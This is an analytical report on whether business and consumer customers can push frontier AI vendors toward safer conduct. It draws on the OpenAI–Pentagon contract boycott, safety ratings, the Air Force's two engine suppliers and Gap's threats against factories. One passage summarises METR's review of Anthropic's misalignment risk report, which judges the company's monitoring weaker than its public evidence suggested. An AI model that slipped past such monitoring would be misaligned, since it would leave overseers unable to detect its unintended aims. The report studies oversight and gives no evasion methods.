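OpenAI announced new terms for its agreement with the Pentagon on March 2, two days after the agreement became public. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the added language bars using OpenAI's tools for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026) reported that Altman called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy."

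Judging by timing alone, customers could have contributed to OpenAI's change to its Pentagon contract. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* credits both objections from OpenAI's employees and users who moved to Claude. But nobody could have known by March 2 how many subscribers had left for good. OpenAI was reacting to bad publicity and feared losses, and its employees may have mattered more than its users because they would have been hard to replace.

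The concession was also easy to make, since the Pentagon readily accepted the new language. One official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that this proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place." Critics doubted that the terms would restrain anyone. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that US governments have previously stretched the meaning of "legal" to cover sweeping surveillance programs, and The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's shifting explanations raised further questions. The new clause forbids "intentional" domestic surveillance, which might still let an agency collect data on Americans while looking for something else.

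QuitGPT had also demanded that OpenAI's executives stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds. There is no sign that the executives agreed. By September the organizers had turned to politicians, with a second campaign, *Bleeding the Future*, that asks them to refuse money from a fund that Brockman helped to set up.

### Consumers and businesses

Consumers left in 2026, while businesses in 2023 mostly made inquiries, probably in large part because consumers had lower switching costs. A person who uses ChatGPT to draft letters can install another app in a minute and has no fine-tuned model or refund agent to rebuild. Many don't need to install anything because they already use another chatbot. In a survey of keen users reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), 82.4% had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months. Anthropic had also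 recently begun letting users import the memories that another chatbot had stored about them.

For such a person, *S* in the opening formula is close to zero. *T* is too, because a monthly plan commits them for a few weeks at most. If the two products are about equally good, even mild disapproval is enough to make leaving worthwhile. Consumers also don't need anyone's approval, whereas a company's legal, security and engineering teams may all have to agree before it can leave.

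But each consumer matters very little to the vendor. It takes almost 21,000 people on a $20 plan to match the invented buyer's $5 million a year. Someone on a free plan may cost the vendor more in computing than they bring in through advertising, so losing them could save it money. Consumers make up for this by leaving in large numbers and attracting publicity, which a business that quietly switches vendors doesn't do. Their departures also hurt the vendor most when the cause is easy to explain. Millions of people could understand a deal with the military over a weekend, but it would be much harder to campaign against a vendor for shortening its tests for biological weapons risk by two weeks.

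### Have any businesses left over safety?

No business is publicly known to have ended a contract with a frontier vendor because of catastrophic risk, or because of how the vendor tested, secured or released its models. The nearest cases fall well short of this. At the University of Edinburgh, one QuitGPT supporter gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year, but the organizers did not say that it had. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 because of concerns about the storage of Microsoft's own data.

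Customers might never leave an AI vendor over its conduct. The hypothetical buyer would have to value leaving at more than $6 million, but most of the harm from an unsafe release would fall on other people. Its managers would also have to explain to shareholders why they had paid for a product that was no better. A company that worries about a vendor's safety is likely to reject the vendor before signing, so it would have no contract to end.

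Customers may also leave a vendor over its conduct without anyone hearing of it. A company can let a contract expire, or take new projects to another vendor, without giving a reason. If it has several complaints, it may find price the easiest to mention. Publicly accusing a former vendor of recklessness could lead to a legal dispute, and the company might want to buy from that vendor again. Contracts often require both sides to keep their dealings confidential.

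Large departures of this kind are still probably rare, since campaigners and rivals' sales teams would have every reason to publicize one. When Psst.org asked QuitGPT's organizers what they had achieved, they listed app removals, canceled subscriptions, resignations and a rally. They did not mention a large company dropping OpenAI, which would have been a bigger achievement. Quiet, partial moves by smaller companies are much harder to rule out, but a vendor that never learns why it lost business has no reason to change its safety conduct in response.

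### What a buyer can see

Buyers learn about a vendor's safety mostly from documents the vendor writes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had much better access than buyers do when it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with misalignment. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR published its review on October 20.

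METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also shared examples with METR that it left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

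A buyer that had read everything Anthropic published would therefore have been too optimistic about Anthropic's monitoring. METR's review corrects this, but the buyer still cannot see the examples or judge how serious they are. The correction also came about three months after the date the risk estimate covered, which is a long time when vendors release new models every few weeks. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited capabilities, the estimate becomes less reassuring as models improve.

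It is also unclear what the buyer's contract would let it do with the review. A weakness in monitoring may not breach any term, and METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. A buyer that wanted to act on such findings would need a clause that refers to them. For example, the contract could let the buyer terminate if a named evaluator concludes that the vendor's safeguards fall below an agreed standard. The buyer would then not need to see the confidential evidence or prove the breach itself.

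Buyers risk punishing the vendors that reveal the most. METR could find fault with Anthropic's report because Anthropic had written one and let outsiders check it. A rival that published less would give its customers less to object to. Similarly, on a smaller scale, researchers learned about Fable 5's hidden limits from Anthropic's own system card. Before leaving a vendor over a critical review, a sensible buyer would compare what several vendors have let outsiders examine and treat missing evidence as a bad sign.

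### Whether any vendor is safer

Comparative ratings offer customers some help in choosing an alternative vendor. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms. They relied on public documents and a voluntary company questionnaire. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, used a narrower method in 2025, scoring companies' published risk management policies against good practice.

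| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| xAI | D | 18% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| Z.ai | D | Not rated |
| DeepSeek | D | Not rated |
| Alibaba | D− | Not rated |

Both ratings rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, with nearly equal scores. The ratings differ on Google and Meta, which suggests that the order in the middle depends heavily on method. In the index, no company scored better than a D for existential safety, the category that covers plans to keep control of AI much more capable than today's. Both ratings are older than the models these companies now sell.

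Whether a buyer can move to a safer vendor therefore depends on which vendor it uses now. A company that uses Grok or DeepSeek can move to a vendor with a clearly better grade. One that leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, or the reverse, gains very little by these measures. If the best rival would remove only a tenth of the danger that concerns the invented buyer, the $6 million cost of moving is justified only if the buyer values removing all of that danger at more than $60 million. With a live second vendor the figure is $30 million, still far more than the value most companies of this size would place on avoiding harm to others.

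Some critics think the differences between vendors hardly matter. Marcus (2026) called for a boycott of the whole industry in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, arguing that frontier companies are knowingly doing something dangerous without a serious plan to control it. Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Marcus considers extinction unlikely and worries more about AI-made pathogens, wars and attacks on infrastructure. On this view, a customer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude moves revenue from one dangerous developer to another.

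To follow Marcus's advice, a business would have to give up frontier models altogether, and most would lose far more by doing so than by changing vendors. Like any boycott, this would also achieve little unless many others joined.

Buyers have a stronger case for rewarding small differences in safety when they assign new work, which they can give to a safer vendor at little extra cost. If two vendors' models suit a project equally well, a slightly better safety record is reason enough to choose one over the other. If many buyers did this, a vendor could expect to gain business by being a little more careful than its rivals, which would then have a reason to catch up. Claude's growth in spring 2026 suggests that customers can reward a vendor this way, although consumers were responding to a public stand on surveillance and weapons, which is weak evidence of how carefully Anthropic tests its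 models.

Switching vendors over conduct only works if buyers can tell which vendor behaves better. A gap of two percentage points in a rating could reflect a better-written policy with no difference in practice, and vendors will improve their written policies if buyers choose on that basis. The added business also helps the chosen vendor build more powerful models faster, which a buyer who shares Marcus's fears might not consider progress.

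### The customers who remain

When customers leave in protest, the vendor also has fewer customers pressing it to change. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 business customers, and 100 of them would support a demand for regular outside audits. If 60 of those 100 leave, only 40 supporters remain, and their share of the vendor's customers falls from 10% to about 4%. The next time the vendor consults its customers, as Anthropic did with more than 100 of them over stored data, it will hear much less about audits. If too few customers left to hurt the vendor, the protest has made safer conduct less likely.

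Customers who leave can keep some influence by saying what would bring them back. QuitGPT's organizers promised to end the boycott once OpenAI had met their demands and someone had verified it, which gives the company a reason to agree. A business can make the same kind of offer privately, and it can move part of its work while still complaining to the vendor. If the invented buyer already used two vendors, it could move nine tenths of its work to the safer one. It would still be a customer of the other, with an account manager to call and a place in any consultation, and that vendor would know how much business it could win back.

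## The US Air Force's second supplier of fighter engines

In February 1984 the US Air Force gave General Electric (GE) three quarters of an order for fighter engines that Pratt & Whitney had expected to win outright. After that, it decided each year how to divide its orders between the two companies. The Air Force had tried for years to get Pratt to fix an unreliable engine, without success. It used dual sourcing to change how Pratt treated it as a customer while still buying from Pratt.

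### Dependence on the F100

Pratt won the contract to develop the F100 engine in 1970. The Air Force put two in each F-15 fighter and later one in each F-16. The main history of what followed is *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* (Drewes, 1987). Drewes was an Air Force colonel who wanted to tell a story the service could be proud of, so his praise for it needs some discounting.

The F100 was extremely powerful for its weight, as the Air Force had asked, but it had two serious faults. One was that disturbed airflow could stall the compressor blades, and if the engine did not recover by itself, the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight. F-15 pilots had recorded 223 of these "stall stagnations" by July 1977. An F-15 could keep flying on its second engine, but the F-16 had only one.

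The F100 also wore out quickly. Each time a pilot pushed the throttle to full power and pulled it back, the hottest parts expanded and shrank. The design allowed for 1,765 such cycles in an engine's lifetime, but pilots flew the new fighters so aggressively that the Air Force came to expect 10,360. Turbine blades cracked and sometimes broke. When the Air Force ordered an immediate safety check, inspectors rejected 23% of 557 engines.

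No other engine was ready to replace the F100. In 1979, strikes at two of Pratt's suppliers cut production, and at the worst point in 1980 the Air Force was 90 to 100 engines short. Two F-16s undergoing tests had to take turns using one engine.

### Who should pay

Pratt's lawyers argued that the company owed the Air Force nothing, because the engine met its specifications, the Air Force had accepted it, and any further improvement was extra work at extra cost. This was a reasonable reading of the contract. Camm's *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, a 1993 RAND study that the Air Force paid for, reports that Pratt's engineers had warned early on that the engine would be expensive to maintain, and that officials had told them not to worry about it yet.

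The Air Force paid for repairs through an improvement program expected to cost $681 million between 1974 and 1985, but it still found Pratt hard to deal with. Its officers once met some of Pratt's best engineers at an Atlanta airport hotel without telling Pratt's top managers, because haggling over terms was holding up the engineers' solutions. Another time, the generals thought Pratt had agreed to share the cost of a digital engine control. After they got the Air Force's $40 million share from Congress, Pratt told them the project would cost $100 million.

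This was a case of hold-up, since the Air Force had built its fighter fleet around one company's engine.

### A rival built with public money

GE had lost the contests for all the newest fighters. In 1975 it began building a demonstration engine from parts of its B-1 bomber engine, spending at least $20 million of its own money. In November 1977 the general in charge of the Air Force's fighters complained that all his aircraft depended on one engine, which gave GE an opportunity.

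The first public money came from the Navy. Congress had given the Navy $41 million to start work on a new engine for its F-14 fighter, but the Navy had not spent it because refitting the aircraft would have cost about $1 billion. In February 1979 the two services agreed that the Air Force would take $33 million of this money. The Air Force then hired GE for $79.7 million to turn the demonstrator into a fighter engine. Camm dates this contract to February and Drewes to March 5.

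GE received about 90% of the new program's money. Pratt's supporters in Congress called this unfair, and the Air Force answered that Pratt had already received more than $2 billion to develop its own fighter engines. Officials at first wanted only a proven fallback, and Drewes writes that few of them expected to buy GE's engine in large numbers.

GE's engine did well in flight tests on the F-16, apart from a cracked fuel tube that forced an emergency landing in January 1981. The Air Force was also lucky that President Reagan revived the canceled B-1 bomber that year, which brought GE orders for 469 closely related engines. Sharing parts and tools with the bomber engines cut the fighter engine's expected production cost by about a quarter.

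Pratt spent much of this time trying to stop the contest. In December 1982 it offered the Air Force almost 2,300 engines at fixed prices, with warranties it had refused to give in 1977 and 1978, and estimated the deal would save $3 billion. The Air Force turned it down. It expected better terms from a competition, and some of Pratt's promises depended on the Air Force first paying to finish improvements to the F100.

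### The split

In May 1983 the Air Force asked both companies to bid for about 2,000 engines over six years. Each had to quote prices for supplying all, three quarters, half or a quarter of the order. Each also had to guarantee the hottest parts for eight years or 3,000 cycles and promise a limit on how often mechanics would need to remove the engine.

Pratt tried to make a split too expensive. If it lost even one engine of the order, the price of its warranty would jump to about three times what the Air Force expected to spend without a warranty. GE's warranty became cheaper as GE's share of the order fell. Two senators asked Congress's auditors, the GAO, to examine the decision. *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984) found that the Air Force had followed its rules. The two bids were comparable for the whole order, but GE's was better for a split order, which GAO attributed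 mainly to the warranty.

On February 3, 1984, the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE for F-16s and 40 from Pratt for F-15s (Camm counts 41). It had already ordered another 120 from Pratt without competition to keep aircraft production on schedule, so Pratt still supplied most of that year's engines.

| Fiscal year | GE | Pratt |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, engines open to competition | 75% | 25% |
| 1985, all engines | 43% | 57% |
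| 1986 | 54% | 46% |
| 1990 | 40% | 60% |

Pratt regained ground in 1986 after it improved its offer. The Los Angeles Times' *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business* reported planned 1990 purchases of 138 engines from Pratt and 93 from GE.

### What improved

Camm compares the older F100 with GE's new engine, the F110, and with the improved F100 that Pratt entered in the contest:

| Measure | Older F100 | GE's F110 | Improved F100 |
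|---|---|---|---|
| Stall stagnations per 1,000 flight hours | 0.2 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Hours of maintenance per flight hour | 8.5 | 3.3 to 4.3 | 4.0 to 4.6 |
| Removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Life of the hottest parts, in cycles | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Drewes found that Pratt charged less per engine than it had before the contest and later cut the price of its warranty significantly. Camm describes the price concessions in the yearly contests as small, and says the companies' everyday dealings with the Air Force changed more. Both companies became more willing to settle problems on the Air Force's terms, and they often accepted contract changes without asking for more money.

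### How much of this competition explains

Pratt had fixed much of the stalling before the Air Force hired GE. Drewes reports that the F-15's stall rate fell from 9 per 1,000 engine hours in early 1976 to 4.1 by the end of 1977. The stall rate of the older F100 in Camm's comparison was already well below that, although the two sources may count stalls differently.

The existing improvement program also addressed durability, and under it the interval between major overhauls rose from 1,250 cycles in 1979 to 4,000 in the improved F100. That engine combined several changes that Pratt was already developing at the Air Force's expense. The people Camm interviewed thought the engineers would have designed the same engines without the warranties.

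Camm concludes that nobody has quantitative evidence of what the competition achieved. Drewes calls the competition "the only sure way to get the best effort," and an article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* credits it with significant savings. But the Air Force's forecast of $3 billion in savings assumed it would buy 250 aircraft a year, and Drewes notes its budget allowed for fewer than 160.

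The strongest argument for competition is its effect on responsiveness, because Pratt's behavior changed when its orders changed. The prospect of a rival had led Pratt to make its offer of December 1982, but Pratt wanted to remain the only supplier in return. Camm finds that the threat alone did not stop Pratt from exploiting its position. Pratt changed its management and behavior after it lost most of the 1984 order. GE became less responsive after its early success. In the fall of 1984, Air Force auditors found problems with purchasing and quality control at GE's main plant, and a few months later the Air Force cut GE's share.

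### The price of a second engine

The Air Force spent $330 million developing the F110 and $227 million on the improved F100. Camm estimates that an entirely new engine would have cost $1.5 billion. The F110's development cost comes to $165,000 per engine if spread over 2,000 engines, but $6.6 million if spread over 50. Thomas Cooper, the assistant secretary who defended the program in Congress, thought two suppliers made sense for 3,000 fighter engines but probably not for 50 transport plane engines.

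A second engine also requires its own spare parts, manuals and trained mechanics, and each factory spreads its fixed costs over fewer engines. A buyer that keeps a second supplier pays these costs as insurance against hold-up.

The insurance has a weakness, because the buyer must keep both suppliers in business. The Air Force paid Pratt much more per engine in 1984 than it would have under a single award, to preserve the competition. Camm explains that both companies came to realize the Air Force would never drop either completely, so each could still take some advantage of it. If each company could count on a quarter of a 160-engine order, for example, they would be competing for only 80 engines.

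### The argument over the F-35

Pratt and GE competed again to supply engines for the F-35, a newer fighter. Pratt's F135 won the original contract, while GE and Rolls-Royce developed an alternative, the F136. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (2009) described the 1980s contest as a possible template and noted that people still disputed its lessons.

Congress funded the F136 for several years against the Pentagon's wishes. The Pentagon argued that finishing the engine would cost nearly $3 billion more and that the savings were too uncertain, and it canceled the engine in 2011. That remaining cost was about nine times what the F110 had cost to develop, without adjusting for inflation. The F110 also had determined supporters inside the Air Force, who were angry with Pratt and wanted an alternative. By 2023, GE and Pratt were competing over engines for the Air Force's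 next fighter, according to AIN's *With the Adaptive-cycle Engine, 'The Great Engine War' in the U.S. Resumes* (2023).

### An AI buyer in the Air Force's place

The Air Force was a dominant customer, and other buyers followed it. The Navy chose the F110 for its F-14s within days of the 1984 decision, and Israel and Turkey soon ordered it too. Pratt's parent company lobbied generals, Congress and the White House to keep the business, which suggests that it mattered a great deal, even though Robert Carlson, the executive who oversaw Pratt, had told a reporter that losing the F100 would hardly matter if the company's new commercial engines succeeded. No single customer matters as much to a frontier AI vendor, least of all a customer the size of the invented buyer.

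The Air Force could also count the engine failures, and it paid for every repair while its own pilots were at risk. An AI buyer is in a similar position when a model is often unavailable or gives wrong answers, and could use a second vendor in much the same way to get a more reliable product. If the vendor neglects security or rushes its safety tests, the buyer has far fewer visible failures to count, and the harm may fall on people outside its organization.

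The engine warranties suggest a partial remedy, since they made the supplier pay for failures without requiring the Air Force to leave. An AI contract could do the same for conduct that a buyer can check. Suppose the invented buyer's vendor had to refund 5% of the yearly fee, or $250,000, whenever it released a major model without publishing an outside evaluator's report. If 400 customers of that size had the same clause, one such release would cost the vendor $100 million. Lock-in would not weaken the penalty, because none of them would have to switch. However, each would need enough bargaining power to get the clause.

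An AI buyer can find a rival supplier more easily than the Air Force could. The Air Force had to pay for one to be developed, whereas the invented buyer can choose among several existing vendors and keep a second one live for about $0.5 million a year. But because it paid for the rival's development, the Air Force could ask for what Pratt's engine lacked. GE concentrated on durability and running costs because the Air Force had said these mattered more than extra thrust. A company that moves to another AI vendor has to accept whatever safety practices that vendor already has. It could not afford to commission a safer frontier model, though a group of customers might pay for an outside audit of a promising second vendor.

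AI work is also easier to divide than engine orders. A gateway can move a tenth of a company's requests in an afternoon, while the Air Force adjusted its shares once a year. But the Air Force made sure that the two engines could do the same job. GE's first version did not fit the F-15, so the Air Force paid for a slimmer one that did. Without it, GE could have competed only for the F-16. Similarly, a company's coding model may not be able to replace the model that answers its customers.

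The Air Force avoided most of the cost of switching by putting GE's engines in new aircraft and leaving Pratt's in the old ones. A company can do the same by giving new projects to a second vendor, and it should see results much sooner. More than six years passed between the general's complaint in 1977 and the first split order, mainly because the Air Force had to wait for a rival engine. The Pentagon did not have to wait for a rival product when it replaced Claude in 2026.

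## Gap's threats to drop factories over working conditions

Until mid-2016, the clothing company Gap mostly offered help to factories that failed its inspections of working conditions. It then began warning them that they could lose its business. Bad conditions in the factories harmed the suppliers' workers and not Gap, whereas Pratt's faulty engines had put the Air Force's own pilots at risk. Gap was therefore closer than the Air Force to the position of an AI buyer that threatens to leave over harm to outsiders.

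In *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, Amengual and Distelhorst (2020) used Gap's records from 2010 to 2019 to compare the two approaches. They found that failing grades led factories to improve only after Gap tied them to the loss of orders. Gap supplied the data and let the researchers interview its managers, but it did not fund the research or control the conclusions.

### How Gap graded its factories

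Gap sold $16.6 billion of goods in 2018 and bought them mainly from factories in countries such as China, India and Vietnam. Inspectors visited each factory about once a year for a day or two. They checked fire exits and ventilation, compared payroll records with the law, and interviewed between 5 and 50 workers. Their list covered more than 700 kinds of violation, from missing protective equipment to verbal abuse.

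Each factory started with full marks and lost points for every violation, and more points for serious or repeated ones. A factory that scored below a fixed line failed. Inspectors did not know the score until they returned to the office and entered their findings into a computer, and Gap did not let factory managers argue for a better grade.

Before mid-2016, a factory that failed got closer monitoring and more help from Gap's social responsibility staff, who might show it how to reorganize production to cut overtime. Gap rarely ended the relationship. From 2010 to 2015, it dropped failing factories at about the same rate as passing ones.

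The help continued after mid-2016, but the managers who placed Gap's orders also began meeting with failing factories and telling them to pass later inspections or risk losing Gap's business. Under an informal "two strikes" rule, a failing factory usually got at least one more chance. Rotman Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations*, a summary from Distelhorst's university, reports that Gap dropped more than 40% of the factories that failed two inspections in a row in 2017 and 2018.

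### Comparing factories on either side of the line

A factory that has an unusually bad inspection will often do better the next time even if nobody intervenes. To separate this from the effect of a failing grade, Amengual and Distelhorst used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares factories just above and just below a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff were 60. Factories that scored 59 and 61 would have nearly the same conditions, and a single blocked exit could explain the difference, but only the first would fail. If factories just below the cutoff then did much better at the next inspection than those just above it, the failing grade would be the likely reason.

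The method would not work if managers could aim for a score just above the line. But they could not know which workers or pay records an inspector would pick, and the scoring formula was complicated. Amengual and Distelhorst found no suspicious cluster of scores just above the line. Factories on either side of the line were also similar in most respects, including how much they sold to Gap and how long they had been selling to it.

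The records covered repeated inspections at 1,366 factories in 33 countries, though only those near the line count towards the main estimates:

| Period and group | Inspections near the line | Effect of failing on the next score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014, help only | 1,164 | −1.2 points | −4.0 to 1.6 |
| 2015 to mid-2016, help only | 172 | −2.2 points | −19.6 to 15.1 |
| Mid-2016 to 2019, help and threats | 275 | +11.6 points | 2.8 to 20.4 |
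| Same period, suppliers for six years or more | 73 | +25.9 points | 9.6 to 42.3 |
| Same period, newer suppliers | 84 | +3.8 points | −10.8 to 18.4 |

The 11.6-point improvement equals 0.8 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary between factories. It made a factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass its next inspection.

### How far to trust the estimates

The finding that help alone achieved nothing rests mostly on 2010 to 2014, when Gap used an older scoring system. The estimate for those years is precise and rules out all but a very small improvement. The estimate for 2015 to mid-2016, under the same scoring system as the later period, is so uncertain that its interval includes the 11.6 points Gap achieved with threats. Comparing only the two periods that share a scoring system would not be enough to be confident that the threats made the difference.

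Gap also began to reinspect some failing factories after about six months instead of a year, which might have made them look better if good conditions are hard to sustain. Excluding these early inspections, the estimated effect ranged from 9.7 to 12.9 points depending on the method, and some of the intervals just included zero. Gap's inspectors might also have been biased, so Amengual and Distelhorst repeated the analysis with inspections by Better Work, a program run by two international agencies. The effect was 29 points, but with only 38 inspections the interval ran from 5.5 to 53.1, so this result supports the direction of the main estimate much better than its size.

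Gap changed in other ways during these years, such as by concentrating its orders on fewer suppliers, which would have made each of them more dependent on it. But before the threats began, a failing grade had made no difference among factories that already sold a lot to Gap.

The estimates might understate the threats' effect. Factories that narrowly passed knew they could lose Gap's orders if they failed later, so some of them may have improved too, and the comparison would not count that improvement.

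Conditions were still far from good after the threats began. Factories that failed an inspection averaged 21.6 violations at that inspection and 16.3 at the next. The most serious violations fell from 0.8 per factory to 0.2. Some of the decline would probably have happened anyway after an unusually bad inspection. Amengual and Distelhorst expect factories to stop improving once they are in no danger of failing, and they note that inspections are poor at detecting some abuses, such as interference with unions.

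### When purchasing staff ignore the code

By 2008, more than 90% of the world's 250 largest companies had a code of conduct for suppliers, but many studies have found that most factories break these codes. Distelhorst and Locke's *Does Compliance Pay* reviews this research and describes major violations persisting at exporters subject to the codes.

One reason is that buyers often make incompatible demands. Nike found that its own purchasing practices had caused factories to break its limits on overtime. If one department tells a factory to limit working hours and another sends it a rush order, the factory can reasonably conclude that the order matters more. Factories took Gap's threat seriously partly because it came from the people who placed the orders.

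Even buyers that drop the worst factories may do little to reward better ones. Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019), in *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, studied a clothing and equipment retailer with a strong reputation for looking after its suppliers' workers. The retailer persuaded factories to improve and dropped those with poor conditions. But the paper reports that factories did not get more orders when they improved, and that those whose conditions worsened tended, if anything, to get more.

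An AI buyer can make the same mistake. If its security team sends the vendor a safety questionnaire while its purchasing team asks only for a bigger discount, the vendor's sales staff will learn that safety doesn't affect the renewal.

### The case for help and long relationships

The political scientist Richard Locke has argued for a more cooperative approach. In his view, many factories break the rules because their managers do not know how to run them differently, and threats encourage managers to hide problems. He argues that a buyer does better to stay for years, share what it knows and work out solutions with the factory. The Gap study partly contradicts this argument, which Amengual, one of the study's researchers, helped develop in a 2009 paper with Locke.

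There is good evidence that some kinds of help improve working conditions. Nike encouraged its clothing suppliers to adopt lean manufacturing, which organizes production to reduce waste and delay. Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke (2015), in *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?*, followed more than 300 factories in eleven developing countries. In factories that adopted lean manufacturing, violations of standards that mainly concern wages and working hours fell by 15 percentage points, but health and safety did not improve. Changing how factories work goes well beyond the advice Gap gave after a failed inspection.

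Gap never stopped helping its suppliers, so the results also do not show that threats work without help. The results are consistent with Hirschman's view that complaints carry more weight when the customer might leave. Long relationships mattered too, but only in combination with threats. Suppliers that had worked with Gap for six years or more responded strongly to threats, perhaps because they earned more from Gap's business or had adapted their operations to it.

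### What the UN expects of a buyer

Many companies base their approach to harmful suppliers on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011, which are not legally binding. The principles define leverage as the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. Under the principles, a company that helps to cause harm should stop doing so and use its leverage to reduce any harm that remains. If the company is linked to the harm only through a supplier, its response should depend on its leverage, how much it needs the supplier, how severe the abuse is, and whether leaving would itself hurt people.

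A company with leverage over a supplier should use it, and one without should try to gain some, for example by offering the supplier help or by joining with other buyers. If it can't gain any, it should consider leaving, after assessing the harm that leaving could do. A factory that lost a third of its orders might dismiss the workers the buyer was trying to protect.

The principles allow a company to stay longer with a "crucial" supplier, meaning one that provides something essential for which no reasonable alternative exists. But the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. While it stays, it has to be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and it has to accept any damage to its reputation, finances or legal position.

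The hypothetical buyer could not easily call its AI vendor crucial, because rivals sell similar models. But switching would cost it $4 million, and the principles do not specify when an alternative is too expensive to be reasonable. A company can also make a vendor crucial by building everything around one model. Under the principles, companies should look for ways to gain leverage, and keeping a second vendor ready is arguably one of them.

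It is less clear when a buyer is linked to an AI vendor's conduct. If the vendor carelessly releases a model that the buyer never uses, and criminals misuse it, the harm may have no direct connection with the buyer's products. Wood argues in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility* that the ability to influence another company can itself create a responsibility to use that influence, where there is a morally significant connection. John Ruggie, who developed the UN's approach, rejected this. If Wood is right, a cloud provider that supplies much of a vendor's computing power has a greater duty to press the vendor over safety than a small customer does.

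### Why a few departures may achieve little

Gap differs from the buyers in Broccardo and colleagues' model of exit and voice, so its success doesn't necessarily contradict their pessimistic conclusion about boycotts. The model has many small consumers, investors and firms. Each polluting firm does a known amount of harm and could prevent it by paying a fixed cost. Consumers can tell which firms are clean, and those who join a boycott buy only from clean firms. Firms choose between clean and polluting production based on which earns more.

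Because selfish customers buy more when a boycott lowers the price, the share of firms that become clean is only

***v* − *k* × *v* × (1 − *v*)**

where *v* is the share of consumers who boycott. The other term, *k*, is the cost of becoming clean divided by how far the price has to fall for the industry to sell everything it makes. It lies between 0 and 1 in the cases the model concentrates on. If *k* is 0.5, a boycott by 10% of consumers leads only 5.5% of firms to become clean. If *k* is 0.9, the figure is 1.9%. The effect catches up as the boycott grows, and a boycott by everyone would make every firm clean.

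These figures assume that people join. In *Exit vs. Voice*, a summary of their work, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2020) conclude that nobody would join unless the pollution were extremely harmful. They base this on how much weight people put on others' welfare in experiments.

Their example of the chemical company DuPont shows why they prefer shareholder votes. In 1984 DuPont could have spent $19 million on incineration to avoid polluting the Ohio River with a toxic chemical that did an estimated $350 million of harm. If all firms faced the same choice, nobody would join a boycott unless some consumers gave other people's losses at least about 4% of the weight they gave their own. But an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would lose only about 19 cents if DuPont paid for incineration, so almost any concern for other people would be enough for that investor to vote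 for it.

A successful shareholder vote spreads the cost over all shareholders, including those who voted against it, but customers have no such vote. Broccardo and colleagues point out that shareholders also lack this power if the company is privately held or one person controls most of the votes.

Among customers, the pessimistic result about boycotts applies only to small ones who act through market prices. Gap alone could hurt a factory, so its threat did not depend on other buyers joining. It could also tell each factory exactly what to do to keep Gap's orders.

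Exit may have wider effects that the model leaves out. Broccardo and colleagues accept that a boycott is better than a vote at persuading more people to care about a problem. *Impact Trickles Down*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that judging exit one firm at a time misses market-wide changes that engagement cannot produce.

### Few vendors, much larger than their buyers

An AI buyer lacks most of what made Gap's threat effective.

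| | Gap and its factories | The invented buyer and a frontier vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's share of the supplier's business | Often more than a third | 0.007%, if the vendor is Anthropic |
| Available suppliers | More than a thousand factories | A handful of vendors |
| Inspection | Yearly visits and interviews with workers | Mostly the vendor's own documents |
| Who adapts to the other | Mainly the factory | Mainly the buyer |

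More than 4,500 companies like the invented buyer would have to act together to account for a third of Anthropic's revenue. Amengual and Distelhorst warn that even in the clothing industry, suppliers may pay less attention to smaller buyers.

A long relationship may also weaken an AI buyer's position. A factory that has sold to Gap for years has more to lose if Gap leaves. But an AI buyer grows more dependent on its vendor over the years, while the vendor hardly adapts to that buyer. The finding that threats worked best on long-standing suppliers therefore gives AI buyers no reason to expect more influence over time.

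Competition between suppliers also helped Gap. *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that factories facing more competition improved most. Frontier AI vendors compete hard for customers, but there are so few of them that a buyer who rejects two or three may have no others to choose from.

Gap's inspectors could also return to a factory and check whether a blocked exit had been cleared. An AI buyer cannot inspect a vendor's training or security in this way, so demanding a change that outsiders can check is closer to what Gap did than asking for a general promise to be careful.

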